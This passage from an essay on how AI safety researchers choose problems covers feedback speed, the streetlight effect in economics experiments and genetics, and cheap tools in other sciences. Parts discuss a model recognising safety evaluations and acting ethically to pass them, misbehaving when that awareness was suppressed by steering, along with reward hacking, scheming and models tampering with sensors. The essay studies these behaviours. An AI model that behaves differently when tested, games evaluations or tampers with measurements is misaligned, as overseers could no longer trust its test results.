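10 costly trials: 0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 0.77

The costly trials do about three times as well. Extra trials don't help much, because the best of a very large group usually scores only a little higher than the best of a large one:

| Number of trials | m(n) | Expected gain at r = 0.1 | Expected gain at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
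| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 |

A thousand cheap trials are only slightly better than two expensive ones. At r = 0.1, the researcher would need tens of trillions of cheap trials to match ten expensive ones.

Cheap trials win if their scores are good enough. With 100 against 10, they need a correlation above about 0.31, or roughly three fifths of the costly trials' 0.5. They can also win on a very small budget. A newcomer with three months may be able to afford only one costly trial, which leaves nothing to choose between and an expected gain of 0, while ten cheap trials would give 0.15. (If the newcomer can abandon a costly project that scores badly and do something average instead, the single costly trial comes out slightly ahead, at 0.20.)

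This calculation assumes that the ideas are independent and that the easy topic's ideas are as valuable as the hard one's. If the hard topic's ideas vary twice as much in value, its expected gain doubles. The calculation also understates the benefit of fast feedback because it leaves out learning. Researchers usually adjust each attempt based on the results of the last, rather than testing 100 unrelated ideas.

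Suppose instead that the researcher tests two versions of an idea, keeps the better one, tests two variations on that, and so on, with the gains adding up. The same budget then buys 50 cheap rounds or 5 costly ones:

50 cheap rounds: 50 × 0.1 × 0.56 ≈ 2.8

5 costly rounds: 5 × 0.5 × 0.56 ≈ 1.4

Now the cheap trials do twice as well, and they would break even at a correlation of only 0.05. When each result improves the next attempt, ten times as many attempts can make up for a signal several times weaker. This is a much better argument for fast feedback than the ability to run many separate experiments.

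But it assumes that there is as much room to improve in the fiftieth round as in the first, and that the scores track true value throughout. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, is a reason to doubt the second assumption. Google DeepMind warns of this problem with proxy tasks and tells researchers to keep looking for ways in which the task and the goal could diverge. In the example, if the correlation falls to zero after 25 cheap rounds, the cheap trials lose their whole lead. If it turns negative, every further round does harm. The same could happen with the vaccine store. Better cooling improves the readings at first, but once the cooling is as good as it can be, only tampering can improve them further.

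Nobody knows what r is for steering experiments or for theoretical work on sensor tampering. Slower topics don't necessarily have a better signal. A theorist may wait two years and then get only the approval of a few colleagues, in which case r may also be low.

### Whether the hard problems have a signal yet

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind uses this as its main example of what pragmatic work can do, and notes that the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

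The example also supports Carol. The model got a perfect score on a set of safety tests because it could tell that they were tests, which is very close to her worry about sensors. Lindsey's team could partially suppress this awareness because it corresponded to a direction in the activations that they could find and subtract. A future model might recognise tests in a way that nobody can isolate so neatly. Even the 8% may not be the true rate, since the suppression was only partial. The DeepMind team says that a core difficulty in such work is checking that a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness and not from a side effect of the intervention.

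The team regards Sonnet 4.5 as one of the best available proxies for more capable models. When the available proxies are very limited, they usually recommend waiting until more advanced models provide better ones. They also recommend giving an exploratory project a fixed period (they use two weeks) and moving on if no proxy task turns up. Under that rule, Alice and Carol would both drop their problem, and doing so would count as good practice.

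Waiting to study a problem makes sense if it appears clearly in models before it becomes dangerous, and there is some evidence that problems do. Google DeepMind lists scheming, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted) among the behaviours that recent models show hints of and earlier ones didn't, so researchers can now study these behaviours in real systems instead of imagining them. But successful tampering leaves no visible sign, so someone waiting for a clear example of it may wait too long. Short timelines make slow theoretical work less likely to finish in time, but they also leave less time to wait for better models to study.

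Like *The Field of AI Alignment*, the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this approach. It argues that once researchers judge interpretability by whether it outperforms methods that ignore a model's insides, the work that survives is whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post's example is natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. A reader can't trace which part of an activation led to the explanation, and the network that writes the explanation may make up the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

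The DeepMind team's partial answer is to turn an explanation into a prediction. If one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply. Anyone with the model's parameters can check this quickly, and a failure would count heavily against the explanation. The test gives a good signal about that specific claim on that model. This approach is less useful for sensor tampering, where nobody has yet proposed a mechanism to test.

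Wentworth and the DeepMind team both think it is easy to do research that makes no real progress, and neither would defend a topic merely because its experiments are quick. They disagree about whether any signal available today tracks success on the hardest problems. The team thinks current models already provide such a signal for many of these problems, while Wentworth thinks most of the field is measuring something else.

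Researchers could settle part of this by ranking several methods for suppressing evaluation awareness on one generation of models, then checking whether the same methods do best on the next. If the rankings hold up over several generations, the proxy tasks are probably better than Wentworth fears. But this only works for failures that people eventually see. To test methods for tampering, someone would first have to train models to tamper in a known way, and a model that learned to tamper from its trainers may be much easier to catch than one that worked it out for itself.

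## A model and an experiment on searching where data already exist

In Wentworth's account, researchers end up under the streetlight because they flinch from harder problems or because funders reward visible progress. The economists Hoelzemann, Manso and two colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that people who reason correctly and never flinch can end up there too. They model a group of searchers who each want the best result for themselves. Once everyone knows that one project is fairly good, all of them may choose it, and nobody finds out whether a better one was available. In the June 2025 version, the economists test this on students playing an online game, then look for the same pattern in forty years of research on the genetics of disease. They also use the genetics research to measure how far scientists favour genes that are cheap to study.

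### How a fairly good project can stop a search

In the model, a group of at least n people chooses among n projects. Each project has a low value L with probability a, a medium value M with probability b, or a high value H with probability c. Everyone knows these probabilities, but not which project has which value.

The game has two periods. In each period, people take turns choosing a project, and they can see what others have picked but not what it was worth. At the end of the period, everyone learns the value of every chosen project. Each person earns the total value of their two choices, even if others pick the same projects.

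Whoever tries an unknown project therefore alone gives up the return from a known one, while everyone can use the result.

Suppose there are five people and five projects, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the values are 0, 5 and 10. An unknown project is worth on average

0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.

If nobody knows anything at the start, spreading out costs nothing, since every project looks the same, and it gives everyone more to go on later. The five people therefore try all five projects. The chance that at least one is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.672, and the chance that the best is worth 5 is about 0.250. In the second period everyone moves to the best project, so each person expects

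3 + (0.672 × 10 + 0.250 × 5) ≈ 10.97.

Now suppose everyone learns before the start that one particular project is worth 5. Someone who tries an unknown project in the first period expects 3 instead of 5, a loss of 2. They also have a 0.2 chance of finding a project worth 10, which would add 5 to their payoff in the second period, so the expected gain is 1. Since the loss is larger than the gain, five people who care only about their own payoffs will all take the known project in both periods. Each gets 10, and the other four projects stay unexplored.

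That first trial would have been worthwhile for the group, because one person would have lost 2 but all five would have gained 1. It would even be worth having people try all four unknown projects, which would raise the average payoff to about 11.35, more than the group gets when it knows nothing. The information does harm only because each person would rather leave the trials to someone else, which economists call free riding. A lone searcher has nobody to leave them to, and the same information raises that person's expected payoff from 7.8 to 10.

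More generally, a person sticks with the medium project if taking it twice beats one trial followed by the better option:

2M > (aL + bM + cH) + cH + (1 − c)M.

This rearranges to the first of the paper's two conditions:

M > (aL + 2cH) / (2 − a − 2b).

The second condition says when the group would have been better off knowing nothing:

M < [(a + aⁿ)L + (1 + c − (1 − c)ⁿ)H] / [2 − b + aⁿ − (1 − c)ⁿ].

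In the example, these are 4 and about 5.63. If the known project is worth less than 4, somebody will still explore. If it is worth more than 5.63, people do better by settling for it than by starting without the information. The information stops the search and leaves everyone worse off only when the project's value is between the two.

This is a fairly narrow range. With the medium project fixed at 5, the high value has to lie between about 8.9 and 12.5. At 13, the prize is large enough for a self-interested person to look for it, and at 8, the group gains from the information. Revealing other kinds of project does little or no harm. If people learn that a project is worth 0, they avoid it and search the other four, and if they learn that one is worth 10, they all take it straight away.

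### Students looking for diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues ran their preregistered experiment in December 2024 with 180 students from the subject pool of the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics. Groups of five searched five mountains, each of which hid a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. The probabilities were the same as in the example. The gems' values varied from round to round among five sets, such as 1, 6 and 11, all of which satisfy both of the model's conditions. Each student played 20 rounds of two periods. The groups changed every five rounds, and students could not communicate. Their earnings included the payoff from one randomly drawn round, so they had a reason to take every round seriously.

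The main experiment used 120 of the students and 480 rounds. In some rounds the players saw nothing at the start, and in others they saw what one of the mountains contained.

| Shown at the start | Rounds | Group payoff, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Rounds in which the group found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| A topaz | 80 | 75% | 89% | 100% |
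| A ruby | 160 | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| A diamond | 80 | 99% | 3% | 100% |

The last column counts only rounds that contained a diamond. After adjusting for differences between sessions, payoff values and stages of the experiment, the economists found that showing a ruby reduced group payoffs by about 5% compared with showing nothing. It reduced the chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Groups that saw a ruby earned about €4.80 more in the first period, because they avoided bad draws, and about €8 less in the second, when the other groups had usually found something better.

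The students explored much more than the model predicts. It predicts that nobody would leave the ruby, but groups tried 45% of the hidden mountains. Attitudes to risk account for some of the extra exploration. The least risk-averse quarter of players were 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to try something else in the first period. Players' behaviour didn't change detectably with practice, and those who made more mistakes in the opening quiz were not detectably more likely to explore.

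An earlier experiment gave similar results. In a draft with the same title, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2022) tested 200 students in Toronto, with exactly one diamond in every round. Showing the ruby reduced individual payoffs by 12% and the group's chance of finding the diamond by 49 percentage points. One player explained that "in most cases choosing the ruby twice gives a higher payoff", but added that they might switch if others were exploring. A further draft of *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* reports losses of 17% in payoffs and 54% in discovery. Across versions, showing the ruby reduced the group's discoveries by about half, while the payoff loss varied from 5% to 17%. The experimenters chose how much more a diamond was worth than a ruby, so the payoff figure is little guide to losses elsewhere.

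In the 2024 experiment, the remaining 60 students played versions in which latecomers could earn nothing. When only the first three people to choose a mountain earned its value, at least two of the five had to look elsewhere to earn anything. Showing a ruby then had no clear effect on group payoffs, but it still reduced exploration by 20 points and the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, though the second result is only weakly significant. When only the first person earned anything, all five spread out regardless of what they had seen, and the ruby's effect disappeared. Each version used three sessions of ten students, so the size of the effect in the first-three version is uncertain. The direction makes sense, because people have less reason to follow others to a project if arriving late means losing the reward.

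### Forty years of searching for disease genes

Tangier disease leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. In 1982 researchers found a moderately promising link to a gene called APOA1, and much of the later work followed that lead. They didn't find the real cause, mutations in a different gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Research on Gardner syndrome, a genetic disease of the colon, began with weak leads and spread across more candidates. Scientists found its cause in 1991, although researchers had published a similar number of papers on each disease.

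Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for this pattern across thousands of diseases between 1980 and 2019. They used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and classed the bottom 60% of scores as low value, the next 30% as medium and the top 10% as high. For each disease, they identified the highest-scoring gene found by 2000. They then compared diseases where that gene was medium value with diseases where it was low value, controlling for the type of disease and the number of later publications.

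Their headline result is that an early medium find made a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years on average. The introduction gives the sample as 3,864 diseases, but the main analysis uses 5,519 and finds smaller effects, of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. The headline numbers match a check limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. When the economists included diseases with as few as six publications, the difference in breakthroughs fell to about 4 points, which could easily be chance. It also fell to about 2 points when they ended the early period in 1995, or when they counted only the top 5% of scores as high.

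Another explanation for the result is that some diseases may have a medium-value gene but no high-value gene to find. To test this, the economists looked only at diseases for which someone had found a high-value gene by 2019. The estimated delay fell to about nine months and was no longer statistically significant. This is a real weakness, but the test is also biased against the theory because it excludes any disease where finding a medium-value gene early kept researchers from finding the high-value one by 2019.

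The evidence that research narrowed is stronger. After the first medium find for a disease, the number of new genes examined per paper dropped by 24% of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. It dropped by 35% after a high-value find. The decline after medium finds held up in nearly all the economists' alternative analyses. But scientists should often look at fewer new genes once they have a good lead, so narrowing alone doesn't show that they made a mistake.

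The genetics data provide less evidence about competition than the experiment does. For diseases with the fewest research teams, an early medium find reduced the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points. For diseases with the most teams, the estimated reduction was 4 points, but it was so uncertain that the true reduction could also be about 17 points. The estimated delays were nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

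### Genes that are cheap to study in mice

Many human genes have a counterpart in mice, inherited from a common ancestor. Scientists can often study the mouse version at lower cost and with fewer ethical constraints. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that human genes with a mouse counterpart entered the scientific literature about 2.6 years earlier than other genes in the same group. They were also about 27% more likely to have received attention before 2000. (Without the grouping, the head start is only about 0.8 years.)

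This is much closer to the question about SAEs and steering than the ruby experiment is, because the genes differ partly in the cost of an experiment. It also fits with an earlier paper, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018), which could predict how many publications a human gene had from a small set of its physical, chemical and biological properties, together with what scientists knew about its counterparts in laboratory organisms.

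However, how easy a gene is to study is hard to separate from its biology. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues. That makes them harder to study with standard methods, but it could also make some of them less important. Even genes that are equally easy to study don't always get equal attention. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, neglected genes are often hits in experiments that measure many genes at once, but researchers drop them when they write up the results.

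The economists also used mouse genes to look for cause and effect. Diseases with early medium finds might differ from others in ways that make breakthroughs harder, so they wanted an instrumental variable, something that made such finds more likely for reasons unrelated to the disease itself. For each disease, they calculated what share of the candidate genes with a mouse counterpart were of medium value. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Scientists tend to reach genes with a mouse counterpart first, so a higher share should make an early medium find more likely, and it did. Each additional 10 percentage points in the share raised the chance that a disease's best early lead was medium by about 7 percentage points.

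In this analysis, an early medium-value find made a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and delayed it by almost 16 years. These effects are so large mostly because the comparison group changed. The main analysis compares diseases with medium-value finds to those with low-value finds. This one compares them to diseases with either low-value or high-value finds, and diseases with an early high-value find have already had their breakthrough by definition. In the main analysis, diseases with medium-value finds were 10.5 points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with low-value finds, and about 62 points less likely than those with high-value finds. The high-value group is nearly six times as large as the low-value group, so averaging the two gaps by group size gives about 54 points without using the mouse data.

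The instrument has other problems. The share of a disease's mouse-related genes that are of medium value may reflect how much there was to find, since a larger share leaves fewer genes that can be of high value. The DisGeNET score also awards 0.2 out of a possible 1 for evidence from laboratory mice and rats, so a gene can rise from low to medium partly because it was easy to study. The mouse data are therefore decent evidence that cheap experiments influence where scientists look first, but much weaker evidence that breakthroughs came later as a result.

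### From known results to cheap tools

In the model, people crowd together because they know what one project is worth. A library like TransformerLens makes interpretability easier to try, but it doesn't show whether the work is valuable.

A published success fits the model more closely. When SAEs worked better than sceptics such as Charbel-Raphaël had expected, they may have come to seem a safe choice, and the model suggests that fewer people would then have tried unproven alternatives. Disappointing results should have the opposite effect. If Google DeepMind's practical tests showed that SAEs were worth little, publishing them was like revealing a topaz, because other researchers could then look elsewhere without repeating the work.

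Cheap tools can still cause free riding, as a small change to the example shows. Hoelzemann and colleagues don't consider this case. Suppose nobody knows what any of the five projects is worth, but one comes with tools that save a fixed amount of effort, s, for anyone who picks it in the first period. If all five people pick it, each expects 3 + s in that period. In the second they keep the project if it turned out to be worth 5 or 10, and otherwise try a new one, which gives an expected

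0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8.

Someone who breaks away to try a different project loses s. But everyone then knows the value of two projects, which raises the expected second-period payoff to 6.08. Breaking away is therefore worth it only if s is less than 1.28.

Suppose the tools save 1.5, half of what an average project yields in one period. All five people stay together, and each expects 3 + 1.5 + 4.8 = 9.3. Without the tools, the five would have spread out and each expected 10.97. The tools leave everyone worse off, and would have to save at least 3.17 to make up for the lost exploration.

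The calculation assumes that the tools help with only one of the projects. If coding agents saved 1.5 on all five, people would be just as spread out as before, and better off. The calculation also assumes that the easy project is no better or worse than the others on average. If people had built tools for it because it looked promising, some of the crowding would be justified.

Both versions of the model require results that everyone can use. Much safety research meets this condition. For example, a published method for detecting hidden goals would be useful to anyone who trains models. The model also assumes that whoever finds a high-value project collects its full value, so someone will always search if the value is high enough. This assumption fits safety research less well, because someone who found a way to prevent an AI catastrophe would receive only a tiny part of the benefit. Researchers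 who care mainly about their own careers might therefore settle for a decent topic even when the best one is worth vastly more to the world. Those who care directly about reducing the risk have a stronger reason to explore.

Whether competition would spread safety researchers out depends on how much of the credit goes to the first team to solve a problem. If that team gets nearly all of it, newcomers have a reason to avoid busy topics. But in many sciences the second team still gets much of the credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

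A busy topic may attract researchers because it is busy. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) model researchers who earn citations by working on an existing topic, whether or not it proves important, but earn none while searching for a new one. In the model, researchers whose careers depend heavily enough on citations stay with a topic even after bad news about it. In data on 857,025 genetics papers, which averaged 2.85 citations a year, those on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer, after allowing for a measure of each gene's importance. Senior scientists and those employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health, who presumably need citations less, tended to work on less crowded genes. A newcomer to AI safety who needs a first publication, a mentor and readers is in nearly the opposite position to these scientists.

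The model also suggests a different remedy from Wentworth's. He wants to recruit people who won't flinch, and the Vienna experiment gives this some support, since players who were less averse to risk explored more. But in the original example, where everyone knows of a project worth 5, the first person to explore expects only 1 less than they would get by staying put. A funder could persuade that person to explore with a payment slightly above 1, and the group would gain 3. For safety research, this would mean paying people to try neglected topics and continuing to support them if they find nothing, provided they publish what they tried.

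## What cheaper tools did in other sciences

Human genes with a mouse counterpart have always been cheaper to study than other genes, so they can't show how scientists respond when a cost changes. Economists have studied two cases in which a tool became much cheaper on a known date, one involving laboratory mice and the other satellite images. In both cases, newcomers arrived and the work done with the tool became more varied. A sociologist's account of cancer research in the 1980s and a large study of AI in the natural sciences suggest the opposite.

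### Mice that came with a contract

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice carry a gene that scientists can switch on or off in a single tissue, and Oncomice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) lists DuPont's conditions for sharing one of these mice with a colleague. Both scientists had to sign a licence, pay a fee and report their progress to DuPont each year, and DuPont gained rights over any commercial product that resulted.

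On 1 July 1998, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced an agreement that gave academic scientists Cre-lox mice on simple terms. A similar agreement for Oncomice followed a year later. Scientists then had only to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

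Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that first described it, so citations roughly show who used each mouse and for what. The economists compared citations to the Cre-lox and Oncomouse articles with citations to articles on mice that had been freely available all along. Most of the freely available mice were knock-out mice, made by disabling a gene. *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the sample as 2,171 articles, only 130 of them on Cre-lox mice or Oncomice.

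After the agreements, those 130 articles received about 30% more citations a year than expected from the comparison group. Citations rose by 38% from laboratory heads who had never cited the article before and by 14% from those who had, though the smaller rise could be chance. The number of citing articles that introduced a keyword new to research on that mouse rose by 26%, while the number with only familiar keywords showed no clear change. The overall increase was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for Oncomice (27%). That makes sense, because the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, had been offering Oncomice in defiance of DuPont since 1992.

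The American Economic Association's explanation is that a high upfront price discourages people with speculative ideas. A laboratory that already has the mouse can keep using it for familiar work, but an outsider won't pay for an experiment that may lead nowhere.

The evidence that more people used the mice is stronger than the evidence that most of them were newcomers. Aghion also reports a check that lets the affected articles follow their own trend over time. In that version, citations from new laboratory heads jump by 12% and those from old ones by 3%, but neither jump is clearly different from zero. Both kinds of citation then grow about 5% a year faster than before.

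"New" also means new to that particular mouse. A geneticist who switched from a knock-out mouse to a Cre-lox mouse would count as a newcomer, and a keyword new to the mouse might already be familiar in biology. If half the field had dropped other work to crowd onto Cre-lox mice, the economists could still have found plenty of entry and variety. They did check one possible downside of openness, and in the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report that the agreements didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

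### Satellite images at half price

NASA's Landsat programme has photographed the Earth from orbit since 1972. From 1985 a private operator ran it, charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing them. When the US government took the programme back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images with one another for free.

Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, calculate the effect on a typical study, which covers three places and needs at least two images of each to show change. The cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000. A laboratory with $20,000 could previously have bought four images, enough for two places. Afterwards it could buy eight, and a laboratory with no money could ask a colleague for copies.

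By 1985, Landsat had taken many clear images of some parts of the Earth but few of others, because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper access should help research on the well-photographed parts most, so the economists compared well-photographed blocks of land, each about 115 miles across, with the others. After 1995, yearly publications on the well-photographed blocks roughly tripled relative to the others. Landsat research also grew faster than other research in earth and environmental science, so a general boom in the field doesn't explain the increase.

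Much of the growth came from universities outside the world's top 50 and from poorer countries. The newcomers often studied questions from their own countries. One paper used Landsat to study a disease that freshwater snails spread in China's Sichuan province, a subject Western users might never have thought of. Papers by newcomers were 15% more likely than those by experienced users to introduce a new study location. They also contained an average of 2.49 words that had not appeared in Landsat abstracts before 1995, compared with 1.73 for experienced users' papers.

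The results on variety are weaker than the publication counts because they don't use the comparison between blocks. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that these results are descriptive. Comparing newcomers with experienced users also favours the newcomers, since an experienced researcher's next paper often continues the last one. Like the mouse study, this one measures variety among a tool's users, so it doesn't show whether environmental scientists as a whole were studying a wider range of things.

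### The oncogene package and the doable problem

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura asked why so many people in the field had moved to one approach within a few years. She interviewed cancer researchers, students and administrators, and watched laboratories at work.

The approach, which Fujimura calls a "standardized package", combined a theory with a set of techniques. The theory was that normal cells contain genes that can turn into oncogenes, which cause cancer. The techniques, known as recombinant DNA methods, allowed biologists to cut, copy and read DNA. Researchers used the theory to decide which genes to look at and how to interpret their results, and the techniques had become routine enough for people outside the original laboratories to use.

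The package supplied what Fujimura calls "doable" problems. A problem is doable if existing techniques can solve it, the laboratory has the skills and equipment or can easily get them, and somebody who matters, such as a funder, wants the answer. Such problems are usually hard to find, but with the package a researcher could identify a protein involved in cancer, copy its gene and read the gene's sequence. One scientist who described these steps to Fujimura said the result "may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information".

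The techniques had become easier. To find out how hard his method was, Walter Gilbert, who helped invent DNA sequencing, gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced anything. The student worked out about 1,000 letters of DNA in seven months. By 1986, machines were doing work that had once filled a thesis. Laboratories could follow published recipe books and order DNA probes for little more than the cost of shipping. These probes are short pieces of DNA that find a matching gene, and are unrelated to the probes used in interpretability. Fujimura points out that they embodied particular hypotheses about what causes cancer, so a laboratory that ordered one also took on some of the theory.

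NIH funding for oncogene research rose from $5.5 million for 54 projects in 1983 to $103.2 million for 648 projects in 1987. Some of this increase may be relabelling, because the NIH only created the category in 1983. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, a category with a longer record, also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. Other work lost funding, including chemotherapy research, which the National Cancer Institute had cut by about 30% in six years, although its director said the reasons were scientific.

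Newcomers had practical reasons to take up oncogene research. A graduate student in immunology switched to oncogenes after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." A senior scientist complained that young academics needed quick data to win their first grant, so they avoided fundamental problems and added a little to a "well-plowed field". Fujimura concludes that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had.

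She had no comparison group, so her study can't separate the effect of cheap techniques from that of generous funding or a promising theory. It also can't show that cancer research was wrong to narrow, and perhaps the field needed to. J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's leading promoters, shared a Nobel Prize in 1989 for the discovery behind it, and drugs such as imatinib, which blocks the product of an oncogene, later transformed the treatment of some cancers.

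Oncomice came out of the same research, since the gene that makes them prone to cancer is an oncogene. So the economists who studied research with these mice found growing variety among users of a tool that was part of the bandwagon Fujimura described. Both accounts can be right, because a topic can take over a field while the people working on it take it in increasingly varied directions.

### AI tools that follow the data, and one that supplied it

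Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. They trained a language model to pick out papers that used AI methods, from older statistical techniques to chatbots, and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

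To compare the range of topics, the team used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how wide a space each batch covered. The AI papers typically covered 4.63% less. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. The team found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to how well funded a topic was.

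Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, but this goes beyond what they measured. They compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to everything else, the overall range didn't shrink. It shrank only if the same scientists would otherwise have studied more scattered topics. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which might place them closer together even when their subjects have little in common. The team says it can't fully establish cause and effect.

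AlphaFold, a different AI tool, had the opposite effect. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise work out through slow experiments. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that previously had no known structure with proteins that had one. Basic research on the first group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the second. They found no sign so far that early drug development had also grown.

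Most of the tools in Hao and colleagues' study need data, so people use them where data already exist. AlphaFold supplied information about proteins that lacked it, which removed one reason for neglecting them.

### When a saving spreads people out

An example with invented numbers shows how the same saving can push researchers in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher values an unusual question of her own at 10 and a popular question at 7. Her own question costs 6 to study and the popular one costs 4. Her own is the better choice because it leaves her 4 ahead instead of 3. But if she has only 5 to spend, she can't afford it and has to work on the popular one.

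A tool that saves 2 on both questions lowers the cost of her own question to 4, which she can afford, so she switches to it. A tool that saves 2 only on the popular question doesn't change her choice. It also draws a better-funded colleague away from his own unusual question, because the popular question now gives him a net gain of 5, while his own still gives him only 4.

Landsat is close to the first case. The price fell by the same amount for every place on Earth, and many newcomers already had a place in mind. The oncogene package is closer to the second. Its techniques worked on almost any gene, but the theory and the funding led people to particular ones. Even so, some researchers brought their own questions. Fujimura describes a scientist who had spent years studying how radiation changes cells. He sent a student to learn the new techniques so that he could test whether radiation damages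 those genes.

Interpretability tools differ from one another on the same points. The table gives a rough placement.

| Tool | What people can use it on | Questions it makes cheaper | Where newcomers get their questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat images | Any place with clear images | Almost anything visible from orbit | Often their own region |
| Cre-lox mice and Oncomice | Particular strains | Many questions about those strains | Often other lines of research |
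| Oncogene package | Genes suspected of causing cancer | How those genes cause it | Mostly the theory, supervisors and funders |
| General activation library | Many open-weight models | Almost anything about a model's internal computations | Their own interests, or courses and problem lists |
| Released dictionary | One model | What its features represent and do | Often the list of features itself |

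Researchers can use a general library such as TransformerLens or nnsight without accepting a particular theory. Someone who doubts that concepts correspond to directions can use it to look for evidence against the idea. Within interpretability, a library should therefore have much the same effect as Landsat and make research more varied. But it makes only one kind of AI safety question easier to study, and it helps very little with scalable oversight or governance. It could therefore also draw people away from other safety topics.

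A dictionary is more like the DNA probes, because anyone who downloads it starts from the assumption that activations are sums of a few features. Users can still ask original questions, since there are thousands of features to search. A lawyer could look for legal concepts and a linguist for grammatical ones. But they will mostly be asking whether a feature exists for something and what it does, and only about the model the dictionary was made for. *The Model Organism Lottery*, for example, ran its SAE experiments on models that already had dictionaries.

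Whether newcomers bring their own questions probably depends less on the software than on how they enter the field. A biologist who turns to a language model because of a puzzle from her own work resembles the Landsat user in Sichuan, while a student who finishes a course and takes a project from a list resembles the immunologist who went where the funding was. Free tools help both, so the mix of the two matters. Nagaraj and colleagues' method would be easy to copy here, by checking whether newcomers' papers introduce more previously unstudied models, behaviours and concepts than established researchers' papers do.

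### Where the comparison breaks down

These effects took years to appear. In the mouse study, citations were 22% higher in the first three years after the agreements and 43% higher in the next three. Google DeepMind released its first large set of dictionaries in 2024, so by the end of 2026 researchers had been able to use them for little more than two years. If people start with the obvious projects and only later think of unusual ones, early figures will overstate how much a tool narrows research.

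But interpretability tools may not get that much time. A satellite image from 1985 becomes more useful with age, because scientists can compare it with a recent one, and a laboratory can keep breeding the same strain of mouse for decades. A dictionary loses much of its value once researchers lose interest in the model it describes. By the time newcomers have run out of obvious questions about one model, the field may have moved to another, and they can ask the same questions about that one.

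Most users of the mice also had no part in negotiating the agreements, and few saw the change coming, so the economists could treat it almost as an experiment. Interpretability tools often follow existing interest, as Gemma Scope 2 did, so comparing models with and without dictionaries would give less clear evidence of the tools' effect. The comparison would also share a limitation with the mouse study, because it could show that new people had started working on Gemma 2 2B but not whether they had left scalable oversight, another part of interpretability or a different science to do so.

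AI safety is also a much younger field. Biologists and earth scientists had long-established journals and citation practices when their tools became cheap, so economists could count papers and see which ones other scientists valued. Many safety researchers publish on forums and company blogs, which databases of journal articles mostly miss, and people still disagree about which work belongs to the field.

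The lack of an agreed measure of success is a bigger problem. Cancer researchers argued about oncogenes, but they all wanted treatments that kept patients alive, and within a couple of decades it was clear whether the theory had helped to produce any. Safety researchers mostly want to prevent failures that haven't happened yet. If those failures never happen, it will be hard to tell whether interpretability prevented them, other work did, or the danger was smaller than people thought. Also, none of these studies measures whether the extra variety was worth having.

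## Counts of papers and applicants

Interpretability is the largest topic in both of the big counts of AI safety papers at conferences. It is much less clear whether its share of the field has grown, because the counts give different figures for its starting share.

### The largest topic at the conferences

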